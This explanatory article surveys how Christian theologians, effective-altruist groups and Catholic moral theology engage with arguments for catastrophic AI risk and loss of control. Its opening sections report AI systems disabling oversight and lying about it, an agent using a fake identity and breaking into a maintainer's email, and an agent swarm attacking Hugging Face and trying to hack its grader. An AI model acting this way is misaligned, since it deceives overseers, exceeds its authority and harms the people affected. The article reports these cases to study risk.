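# Religious thinkers and groups who accept arguments for catastrophic AI risk

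## The danger argument and the religious doctrines it meets

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found the field, all raised the possibility that machines could escape human control. For decades, mainly computer scientists and philosophers worried about it, and few of them argued from religious premises. Some theologians, advisers to clergy and faith-based groups, most of them Christian, now accept all or part of the argument that AI poses this risk.

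Most of these people also believe that human beings are unique on earth, because God made them in his image or gave them a rational soul, and that God cares about the course of history. Other believers dismiss the danger because of the same beliefs, arguing that a machine cannot truly think or that God would not let one destroy humanity. Whether the doctrines conflict with the argument depends on what the argument claims and how much of it a person accepts.

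### The loss-of-control argument

Criminals and governments could do great harm with AI, and nobody needs a theory of machine minds to see why. The argument that runs into religious doctrine is about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems whose actions matter greatly. It has three steps:

1. AI systems grow more capable. At some point they match or exceed people at all or nearly all mental tasks, which is the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. Later they far exceed the best humans at nearly all such tasks, which is superintelligence.
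2. The goals these systems pursue may differ from what people intend. Alignment is the work of making a system reliably pursue what its makers and users want, and it remains unfinished.
3. Beyond some point people cannot correct the systems. One that plans better than its overseers, and has access to computers and money, could evade monitoring and stop anyone from shutting it down.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, names three conditions that closely fit these steps: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The opportunity depends on what the system can access. An AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities for harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks, and people grant that access, often under commercial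 pressure to skimp on safeguards.

In the step about goals, a machine can end up with the wrong goals without turning wicked. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers did not improve. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things.

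The evidence that people may be unable to correct such systems is partial but no longer hypothetical. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. A sceptic can fairly reply that the instruction invited this behaviour. Field relates a case that is harder to dismiss. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

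Experts still disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control is plausible. Those who doubt it argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, because agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgement soon looked outdated when, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, though no one had asked them to.

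Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. This is important for religious readers because it leaves open what a machine is, though whether something without a soul can be dangerous remains disputed.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Definitions of loss of control differ in strictness and in the outcomes they cover. Under the European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases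 where people passively cede control and no machine rebels.

Even a permanent loss of control over AI might not kill everyone. According to the paper *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the results would range in severity from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, also distinguished takeover from extinction in his Toronto lectures in November. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which an ordinary person or a president would be as helpless against them as one individual against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said that "even if we don't die", a takeover would be "sort of the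 end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

Three outcomes need separate names. A catastrophe brings mass death or collapse, whether or not humanity recovers. Extinction leaves nobody alive. Christiano describes a case between the two, in which humanity survives but never governs itself again. The term "existential risk" covers both extinction and that kind of permanent ruin, so it is easily misunderstood in arguments with believers. A Christian who is sure that humanity will not die out has not ruled out every existential risk.

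### Two doctrines that seem to stand in the way

The first doctrine is human uniqueness. Jews and Christians teach, from the first chapter of Genesis, that humans are the only earthly creatures God made in his own image. According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, only humans among visible creatures are "able to know and love" their creator, and God creates each human soul directly. Catholic thinkers after Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, call this soul rational, meaning that it is the immaterial principle by which humans understand and choose. In the catechism paragraphs that Aquinas College reprints, the soul's powers are "intellect and will".

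Providence, the other doctrine, is God's care for and direction of the world and its history. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says that God "protects and governs all things which he has made". Catholics believe that humans also take part in this work. A few paragraphs later, the Catechism says that they have the power of "freely sharing in his providence", and with it a responsibility for the earth.

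The doctrine of human uniqueness concerns the argument's account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. If understanding requires an immaterial soul, a machine cannot understand anything, and talk of its intelligence and goals seems confused. The doctrine of providence concerns only the outcome, especially extinction, which some Christians think God would not permit.

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, gives an example of the objection from uniqueness. He told the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now, in its September 2026 report *AI takeover*, that the belief in inevitable superintelligence is "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". By itself, this remark denies only that superintelligence is inevitable. He also argues that rival superintelligent factions, if they ever existed, would probably destroy one another. Such a conflict could still harm the people living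 among them.

### Three degrees of acceptance

A person who accepts the danger from AI may be accepting any of three claims:

1. Possibility: an AI catastrophe could happen.
2. Urgency: such a catastrophe is likely enough to require action now.
3. Extinction: such a catastrophe could end humanity, in the plain sense that no human beings would remain.

A person can fully accept possibility and urgency and still deny extinction without contradiction. Urgency depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and a disaster can be bad enough to be urgent even if most people survive it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano sees the risk of takeover over the coming year as closer to 10% than to 1%. If the risk is 10% and a takeover would kill only one in a hundred of the roughly eight billion people alive,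 the expected toll is eight million deaths. If the risk is 1%, the expected toll is still 800,000. A believer who is certain that God will preserve the human race has no less reason than anyone else to try to prevent those deaths.

Conversely, someone may accept the claim about extinction but reject the one about urgency, because they think AI could in principle kill everyone but consider the chance too remote to act on.

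John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, takes a position between these claims. He told Evangelicals Now that the possibility of human extinction "seems overblown", but that AI agents are undoubtedly capable of "catastrophic damage" to computer and internet-based systems, especially in the hands of evil-intentioned people. The catastrophe he accepts as possible is damage to computer systems, most likely caused by human malice, so someone could agree with him entirely and still think the loss-of-control argument is mistaken. A religious leader who warns of catastrophe from AI may therefore not be warning about loss of control.

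### The calls to slow down in 2026

The religious debate sharpened in the second half of 2026, when many people who build AI began asking for the means to slow it down. In July, employees of leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the work. They did not ask for an immediate halt. The first signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*, for the Catholic news service OSV News,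 that nearly 1,400 people had signed by 23 September. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appeared on Saturday 12 September, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better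 aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as capabilities grew.

His plan calls for outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. By pacing, he does not mean halting. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

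Christiano gave the starkest warning. He opened his lectures by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but told an interviewer that he spoke as a private citizen.

These are the judgements of well-placed people, and there is no record of past takeovers against which to check a probability of takeover. They are also mostly claims of possibility and urgency. The employees wrote of losing control, and Amodei's figure was for financial damage. Extinction entered the public argument that September. Evangelicals Now reported that a leading Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent.

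Christians who follow the subject disagree about how much weight the warnings deserve as testimony. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, told OSV News that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, and that others should respect their judgement. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. But he granted that AI "potentially endangers much", and said that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. His suspicion has some force against a chief executive with shares to sell, but less against Christiano, who wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they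 can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted to his interviewer that few people share that view.

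## Christian effective altruists and the case from stewardship

A small group of Christians began addressing the danger from AI through their interest in charity, years before the industry's warnings of 2026. They belong to effective altruism, a largely secular movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many effective altruists work on AI risk. The Christians among them base their views on what a believer should do with a career on stewardship, the duty to look after what God has entrusted to human beings.

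### A small organisation with two names

Effective Altruism for Christians began as an online community. Its Facebook group had 427 members by September 2018, according to Morell's *How large is the community of Christians involved in effective altruism?* (2018). The community held its first annual conference in April 2019, according to EA for Christians' *Upcoming Events*, and runs a weekly online discussion and a four-week introductory course. To support this work, its organisers registered a charity, Christians for Impact, in England and Wales in August 2021 and a sister charity in Delaware that October, according to EA for Christians.

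Christians for Impact, a charity that gives career advice, describes the older community as one of its projects. J. D. Bauman leads both. Members come from Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Anabaptist churches, and the charity adheres to the Apostles' and Nicene creeds, according to its *Our Story*. Alexandra Voica, the charity's marketing lead and first full-time employee, compares it to 80,000 Hours, a secular service for advice on high-impact careers.

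EA for Christians is small. Voica counts more than 2,500 newsletter subscribers and about 300 people at the 2025 conferences in London and Washington. Bauman and Brown (2025), in *Advertise Christians for Impact (EA for Christians)*, report a budget of about $200,000 a year and more than 100 individual advice sessions. In 2024 the group estimated that the whole movement contained "over 500 Christians".

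AI is one of many interests for Christian effective altruists. Christians for Impact lists ten problems on its website, including global poverty, missions and human trafficking. Poverty was the highest priority in an EA for Christians survey of its members, which received 156 replies. Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, spoke on AI at the group's academic workshop in London in April 2023, according to its *Academic Workshop 2023*. A May 2024 workshop, which the group's *Academic Workshop* announced with Virginia Theological Seminary, dealt with longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is among the most important moral priorities.

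There is little evidence that any of this has moved people into AI work. Bauman's *EA for Christians Annual Survey results* reports that about 30% of the 78 respondents to a 2022 community survey said EA for Christians had improved their career plans, while a little over 60% said it had made no difference. In one of the testimonies in the group's *Our Impact*, an economics student remembers reading a few of its blog posts while moving from research on Eastern Europe to research on AI governance.

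### How practising Christians rank extinction

The group has better evidence about Christians outside its own circle. In May 2022 it surveyed 400 Christians in the United States and Britain, aged 18 to 64, who take part in both public and private religious activities. Hautala, in *Results from a survey of 400 Christians on EA related topics*, published the answers. Respondents ranked six causes by how important it was that each receive more donations, and ticked any causes on a similar list that they would personally refuse to fund. The answers for four causes were:

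| Cause | Ranked first (of 396) | Ranked last (of 396) | Would not donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty and health in poor countries | 196 | 21 | 4% |
| Global risks unlikely to cause extinction, such as pandemics and nuclear war | 52 | 26 | 14.9% |
| Human extinction | 30 | 82 | 25% |
| People's lives in hundreds of years' time | 12 | 100 | 27.5% |

These Christians were more willing to pay to prevent a catastrophe that humanity survives than to prevent extinction, as one would expect if many of them think God has ruled extinction out. But the question mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only as examples of survivable catastrophes, and concrete examples may have attracted support. The survey had no non-Christian comparison group, so it can't show how much of the pattern is due to faith. It also didn't ask about AI by name, and it took place six months before ChatGPT came out. Among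 respondents, 48% agreed that we owe more to people alive now than to future people, and about a quarter disagreed.

### The 2025 case for working on AI risk

Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* (2025) is the group's main statement on the subject. Its researchers did the work in March and April 2025 and call it a "shallow-moderate" investigation. They judge AI by the three tests that effective altruists apply to any cause, which are importance (how much good or harm is at stake), neglectedness (how few people already work on the problem) and tractability (how much good extra effort would do). They rate the stakes as global and the potential impacts as huge. They call AI risk "relatively very neglected", citing an estimate by 80,000 Hours that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. They think the problem is tractable in principle, especially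 through governance, but that its tractability in practice is unclear.

The estimate of 300 people was three years old by 2025. The doubt about tractability is more serious, since working on a huge and neglected problem is a poor career choice if the work will not affect it. Christians for Impact admits that its overall rating is less certain than its ratings of most other problems, because the biggest dangers come from abilities AI did not yet have.

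The three tests from effective altruism are not specifically Christian. Christian effective altruists draw on faith to explain why a believer should care, and in what spirit. They argue that God made human beings able to invent and use technology, so that ability is part of creation and people must answer to God for what they do with it. This reasoning would apply equally to a plough or a vaccine. Stewardship therefore makes AI a Christian's responsibility, but the case for its urgency rests on the three tests.

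Christian love crosses social boundaries, so AI developers should consider everyone's benefit and must not endanger or neglect the "least of these", Jesus's phrase for people in need. Love also brings responsibility, so the decision whether to pursue a very risky technology at all should rest on careful discernment, not profit.

Hope is the most distinctive part of the case made by Christians for Impact, which contrasts it with the belief that AI's course is inevitable, the expectation that AI will bring paradise on earth, and despair. Rejecting inevitability matters in practice because people who think nobody can slow AI down have no reason to try. But hope is not evidence that rival companies and governments will agree to slow down. For the worst case, Christians for Impact quotes Jesus telling his disciples to "stand up and lift up your heads" when the terrible events before his return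 begin.

Christians for Impact condemns four motives for building AI. The first is idolatry, the wish to create a god. The second is the wish to replace humanity. It cites Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who has called AIs humanity's rightful heirs, and Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. The third is hubris, like that of the builders of the Tower of Babel, who tried to reach heaven. The last is recklessness, which includes thinking that one must personally bring about utopia, believing that one's own group matters more and so should have the powerful AI, and rushing to build a machine in time to make oneself immortal.

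In the dispute with Page and Sutton, human uniqueness counts in favour of taking the danger seriously. Someone who believes that only humans on earth bear God's image has a clear reason to refuse to hand the world over to cleverer successors. But bad motives are only loosely connected to loss of control, which can also come from honest mistakes in training. Recklessness is the fault on the list most directly related to that danger.

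Christians for Impact counts gradual surrender as a form of loss of control, in which people hand over jobs and decisions bit by bit, often because competitors are doing so. It also lists dangers that secular reports rarely single out: governments could use AI surveillance to persecute Christians, and influential AI systems could permanently fix unchristian values in society. The group replies briefly to two religious objections, that a machine has no soul and that God would not allow an AI catastrophe. In reply to the second, it says that none of the risks it lists depends on human extinction being possible.

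In its career advice, Christians for Impact recommends technical safety research, governance, journalism, advocacy and support jobs, but warns that working for a leading AI developer carries a significant risk of harm. It gives the example of training models on human feedback, which counts as a safety technique but also made ChatGPT and its competitors possible.

The capability figures from Christians for Impact are badly out of date. The group reported that in early 2025 AI models could manage tasks of around 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument rested on a forecast of rapid progress, so the old figures make it look weaker than it now is.

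### Brennan's objection

In April 2026 Bauman, the philosopher Dominic Roser and David Zhang, who works on British policy, published *All The Lives You Can Change*, Christians for Impact's introduction to effective altruism for Christians. In a review, *Christians and effective altruism*, the essayist Ozy Brennan recommended the book to devout readers but thought it went wrong on AI. Brennan, an effective altruist and an atheist, complained that it is not Christian enough. Christianity makes claims of fact, so Christians who believe them should end up with different priorities from atheists. Bauman and his co-authors seemed to Brennan to have written down the secular conclusion first and then filled in whatever arguments they could find.

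According to Brennan, most people who work on AI safety believe that it is extremely difficult to teach an AI to want safe things, that failure might kill every human being, and that this would destroy all the value in the universe. Someone who accepts none of those beliefs has a weak case for treating AI risk as overwhelmingly important, and Brennan argues that Christians have grounds to reject all three. Christians believe they already know how human history will end, and that AI will not end it. They expect a world to come of infinite goodness, so the end of humanity as it now exists would not be the end of value. Almost all of them also think morality is objective, which Brennan says should make alignment easier. Brennan grants that AI is a powerful technology and that some Christians should spend their careers making it go well.

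#### Whether humanity could die out

In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022), Peter Wygnański, a Catholic priest who once trained in electronic engineering, argues that Christians have no grounds for presuming that Christ would return just in time to stop humanity from destroying itself. He draws on recent theologians who hold that God has not fixed the date of Christ's return and that it depends partly on what people do. Early Christians thought something similar. Tertullian, writing around the year 200, mentioned prayers to delay the end of the world. Wygnański reasons that if human beings have a part in God's plan, they can fail at it, just as a believer can abandon the faith through his own fault.

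A former Catholic replied to him that the creeds say Christ will come to judge "the living and the dead", so some people must still be alive when he comes. That objection is hard to answer for Christians who recite those creeds, as Christians for Impact does. Even if the date of Christ's return can move, it doesn't follow that humanity could die out before then.

It is safer to grant Brennan the point, though doing so greatly weakens the argument. In *Christianity & Existential Risk*, an early post for the Christian group, Wohlever Sánchez quoted a well-known secular calculation. If an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of 10^16 lives, nearly all of them in the future, then cutting its probability by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 lives, or a hundred million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same cut saves at most 80. So Brennan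 is right that the word "overwhelming" depends heavily on extinction, or on some other loss that reaches just as far into the future.

This leaves an ordinary comparison between causes, in which AI could still do well. Suppose that an AI disaster would kill half of humanity and that some project lowers its probability by a thousandth of a percentage point. The project would save 40,000 lives in expectation. One question in Hautala's survey described a hypothetical charity that saves five lives for $25,000, and at that price 40,000 lives would cost $200 million. Any project that reduced the risk by the same amount for less would be a better use of the money. Christians for Impact was unsure whether such projects exist when it rated tractability.

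The long-term future still matters too. If humanity survives but AI systems run its affairs or lock in its values, the harm could last for as many generations as God allows. Brennan thinks Christians interested in the future should concentrate on those two dangers, and Christians for Impact had already included both in 2025.

#### Whether the world to come makes up for it

Christians have always taken death in this world seriously, despite the promise of a better one. They run hospitals and consider murder a grave sin even when the victim goes to heaven. Something of eternal value might also be lost if history ended early, because people who are never born cannot know God. Wygnański looks forward to saints, prayer and music that nobody has yet imagined, and calls on people to love their descendants as a parent would. The philosopher Stefan Riedener has used Aquinas's moral thought to examine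 the loss, in a paper on the reading list of EA Forum's *Effective Altruism for Christians*. Still, Brennan claims only that Christians should think extinction less bad than atheists do, which is difficult to deny for anyone who expects infinite goodness afterwards.

*Christians should be longtermists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to believers who might object that Christ could return soon and make any long-term effort pointless. It gives the example of a computer game that warned its player that only five turns were left, so he reasonably spent all his gold. Christians have had no such warning. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that even he does not know the hour.

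#### Whether objective morality makes alignment easier

Brennan says that on a secular view, human values are one complicated set of goals among many similar sets, most of which would be disastrous, and nothing marks out the right one. But if Christianity is true, morality is "a fact about the universe", so the right goals differ in kind from the wrong ones. One could strengthen this argument by adding that a sufficiently intelligent system might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and so might become safer as its reasoning improved.

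But even if a correct answer exists, a machine may not learn it, or may learn it and not act on it. Christians for Impact gives the example of a dog whose owners train it to stay off the sofa. The rule is clear, but the dog may learn only to stay off while people are watching. The Christian doctrine of sin gives Christians a further reason for doubt, since Paul complains in Romans that he does the evil he does not want to do. In Christian tradition, fallen angels are also far more intelligent than humans and know God's law, but hate it. A reader who replied to Brennan similarly tended to see superintelligent AI as a potential Antichrist.

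This step also has two smaller problems. Many atheist philosophers believe in objective morality too, so any comfort it offers is not specific to Christians. And Christians disagree about war, punishment and much else, so an engineer would have to choose whose account of the moral facts to use. Of Brennan's steps, this one gives Christians the weakest reason to worry less about AI.

#### Whether the work would make any difference

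Bauman and his co-authors had tried to answer the objection from providence by arguing that God may carry out his plans through human actions, so a Christian may work to prevent extinction even while trusting that it will never happen. Brennan replies that if God is certain to prevent extinction, the work changes nothing, and effective altruists judge work by what it changes. If possibly being God's instrument were reason enough, it would justify almost any occupation, including ones that effective altruists think achieve relatively little. In Brennan's view, the argument would justify work on existential risk "at the cost of effective altruism itself".

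Wohlever Sánchez had offered a different defence, arguing that if God's control made it pointless to prevent disasters, it would also be pointless to relieve poverty, which the Bible commands. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Christians believe that God has promised to preserve humanity until Christ returns, while hardly any believe he has promised that nobody will go hungry. Brennan's reply therefore works against anyone who counts only extinction, but it fails if deaths in disasters that fall short of extinction also count. Brennan half concedes this by suggesting that God might let civilisation collapse to stop a pandemic that would kill everyone, in which case preventing the pandemic would also have prevented the collapse.

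Brennan also argues that if non-Christians risk eternal torment, converting them looks more urgent than anything to do with computers, and doubts that the results of evangelism are harder to measure than those of alignment research. Many believers do not reason this way. In Hautala's survey, only 27% agreed that Christians should put evangelism above other causes, though a survey cannot settle whether they should. Brennan accepts that the Bible commands both evangelism and care for the poor. If so, AI work can have a share of Christian effort without having the largest share.

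A more sympathetic reviewer, in *Book review*, sees no deep conflict between Christian ideas and effective altruism, and reports that about half the Christian philosophers in one Facebook group are effective altruists of some kind. Brennan could agree with both points, since the dispute is over which causes such people should choose. Brennan is right to dispute the word "overwhelming", because a Christian who is sure that humanity will survive cannot simply adopt the secular ranking of causes. But in 2025 Christians for Impact claimed only that the risks from AI are very significant, not that they outrank every other cause. It also claimed that some Christians should work on them, and Brennan agrees.

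### Jewish and Muslim groups

Jewish and Muslim effective altruists have published almost nothing on AI risk. EA for Jews hired its first managing director, Hillel Ehrenreich, in 2022 and started an introductory fellowship and a programme of Friday night dinners. Ehrenreich has lectured on what Jewish texts say about obligations to the global poor, animals and future generations, according to My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Perspectives on Effective Altruism*. The group came closest to AI with an event on "Jewish futurism", where the scholar David Zvi Kalman was to discuss rapid technological change, according to My Jewish Learning's *Frontiers of Jewish Thought*.

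Muslims for Effective Altruism had about 50 members in 2023 and ran entirely on volunteers. Its organisers had hoped to produce detailed research on where Islamic thought and effective altruism agree and differ, but admitted that their only substantial piece so far was about direct cash transfers to the poor. Most of the posts collected in the EA Forum's *EA and Islam* are about Muslim giving, though one makes an Islamic case for longtermism.

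The Future of Life Institute, a secular organisation that campaigns on AI risk, has published a Jewish and an Islamic essay on AI. The Jewish contributor considers how to value machines that behave like people. The Islamic essay, *The Future and the Artificial*, criticises promises of a paradise built with AI. Neither essay comes from a religious effective-altruism group. The Jewish and Muslim groups have so few people and so little money that their silence is poor evidence of what Judaism or Islam implies about the danger.

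## Why extinction would be wrong in Catholic moral theology

Ozy Brennan complained that Christian effective altruists had started from a secular conclusion and then looked for arguments for it. Stefan Riedener, a philosopher then at the University of Zurich, had already tried to work in the other direction. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), he starts from the moral thought of Thomas Aquinas and asks what it implies about human extinction. He concludes that Christians should agree with effective altruists that reducing the risk of extinction is extremely important, but for different reasons.

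He argues this only for cases in which people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes their place. He also asks what humanity as a whole, rather than any one person, ought to do.

### The calculation he starts from

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare in total. To show why they should care so much about extinction, Riedener compares two futures. In one, humanity dies out this century. In the other, it survives for another billion years, with an average of 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. A humanity that survived would then contain

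10^9 years × 10^10 people ÷ 100 years per life = 10^17 future lives.

Raising the chance of survival by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth as much as saving a billion people for certain (10^17 × 10^-8 = 10^9). That is ten times Wohlever Sánchez's figure, because Riedener assumes ten times as many lives.

Nearly all of those billion lives come from the assumed length of the future. If humanity had only another thousand years, the same assumptions would give 10^11 lives, and the same improvement would be worth a thousand lives. A Christian who believes that Christ could return in any century has no grounds for assuming the full billion years.

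Riedener allows that Christian love might simply mean increasing welfare wherever one can, in which case the utilitarian calculation would apply to Christians unchanged. But he suspects that love is "more about making people happy than about making happy people", so he looks for an argument that doesn't depend on that calculation.

### Three premises from Aquinas

#### Natural law

Aquinas taught that God governs the universe by a plan, and that people can learn part of it from the inclinations God gave them. People tend to preserve themselves, as everything that exists does; they have and raise young, as other animals do; and they seek the truth about God, because they can reason. Having children is a duty of humanity as a whole, so a celibate monk does nothing wrong. But if humanity destroyed itself, the whole species would fail in that duty. It would also fail permanently in every other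 part of its purpose, because no one would be left to pursue it. Riedener calls this "a total moral failure of us as a species".

"Total" seems too strong. Extinction would stop anyone from fulfilling the human purpose in future, but it would not undo what earlier generations had achieved. One could also ask why a species should go on indefinitely when it is natural for each of its members to die. Riedener answers this in a revised version of the paper, published in *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer. He says that it can be wrong to prolong a person's life past its natural end, but that a species has no such end because it doesn't age.

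#### Humility

Aquinas considered pride the gravest of sins. A proud man "aims higher than he is" and claims powers that belong to God, including the power over life and death. Riedener argues that causing our own extinction would be prideful in two ways. In most scenarios, people lose control of something they made, such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or AI, which means they overestimated their mastery of it. They would also have determined, without any authority to do so, whether quadrillions of people would ever live.

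The charge of overestimated mastery closely fits loss of control over AI, but the charge about life and death is weaker. Aquinas was discussing killing, and Riedener extends the idea to preventing people from coming into existence. As far as Riedener can tell, Aquinas never considered whether even contraception intrudes on God's power over life, although the Catholic Church has since argued that it does.

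#### The value of humanity

Aquinas held that humans are the only bodily creatures able to know God, which makes them God's image and the most valuable things in the material world. Riedener says that, to a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world whose sole inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas the two differ in kind, because after human extinction nothing in material creation would bear God's image. The universe would also lose part of the variety that makes it perfect.

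*It is good for us to be here* uses the theology of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, to argue against the view that having children is wrong. In its account, the natural world reaches its proper end "with and through the human person", which is the Catholic answer to anyone who might object that the rest of nature would do better without us. Riedener argues that human uniqueness, which leads some believers to dismiss the danger from AI, is the reason a world without humans would be such a loss.

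#### How much of Aquinas a reader must accept

The premises are independent, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. Riedener rejects or at least doubts several of Aquinas's applications of them, including the absolute ban on suicide and the claim that animals exist for human use. He argues that any plausible milder reading of the premises still implies that extinction would be wrong. A traditional Catholic reaches this conclusion more easily, because if suicide is always wrong, humanity may never end itself on purpose. In the revised version, Riedener adds that a secular reader can find similar ideas in Immanuel Kant, who thought that humans are the only material creatures that are ends in themselves and that they have a duty to develop their powers.

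### How strong the duty is

Aquinas introduced what philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may never aim at an evil but may sometimes cause one as a side effect of pursuing something good. His example is a man who kills an attacker while meaning only to save his own life. Hardly anyone who builds a dangerous technology means to end the human race, so the doctrine might seem to imply that well-meaning engineers would do no wrong even if their work killed everyone.

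Riedener replies that Aquinas attached conditions, which concern how good the intended result is, how bad the side effect is, and whether one could get the good result without the harm. Aquinas also held that someone who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide. A lecturer who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time doesn't want to hit anybody, but still acts wrongly. Riedener thinks humanity is behaving like that driver. He argues that humanity is obliged to pursue research on the risks and international measures for peace or AI safety, because these would lower the danger while giving up little of what the technologies promise.

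That cost estimate is easier to accept for safety research than for slowing AI down, which Dario Amodei proposed in 2026. If AI would speed up medicine, a slowdown means some patients will die waiting for treatments they would otherwise have had. Anyone who applies Aquinas's conditions to a slowdown has to count those deaths, though there would have to be very many to outweigh a serious risk to everyone.

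The resulting duty is negative, meaning a duty not to do harm, and perfect, meaning it leaves no choice about when to comply. Charity is an imperfect duty, because a giver may choose whom to help and how much to give. A utilitarian treats preventing extinction and feeding the hungry as two ways of doing good, and can trade one against the other. On Riedener's view, a society that recklessly endangers everyone cannot make up for it with generous foreign aid. He accepts that meeting the duty may leave Christians with considerably less money for traditional charity.

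The duty does not justify every means of reducing the risk. Even if killing an innocent scientist would make extinction less likely, a follower of Aquinas may not do it, whereas a utilitarian presumably ought to. Followers of Aquinas also may not, in general, lie or steal for that purpose. Riedener expects these limits to make little practical difference, since the obvious measures are research and political agreements.

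### Whether extinction is still the worst evil

Riedener's premises imply a ranking of evils, though he does not state one explicitly. In this ranking, extinction is worse than any smaller disaster because only extinction ends the species and removes God's image from the material world. Avoiding extinction takes precedence over almsgiving but does not override the ban on murder.

The number of future people matters far less in Riedener's argument than in a utilitarian one. The failure under natural law and the loss of God's image would be the same whether humanity had a thousand years left or a billion. But Riedener still needs expected value to some extent. Aquinas wrote that unforeseen consequences that seldom follow from an act do not make it worse. Riedener says this can't be right, since throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it would kill a passer-by in only 5% of cases. He writes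 that Aquinas "lacked the concept of expected value" and that a modern reader should use it, or something close to it, when applying the doctrine of double effect.

Probabilities therefore still matter when people judge whether a risk is acceptable. Riedener does not say how small a risk of extinction would have to be, but the estimates he cites are so high that he hardly needs to. An informal poll of risk experts in 2008 gave a 19% chance of extinction this century, and the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 9.5% chance over a hundred years. Neither figure is a measurement, but no one would let a driver impose a risk that high on a single pedestrian.

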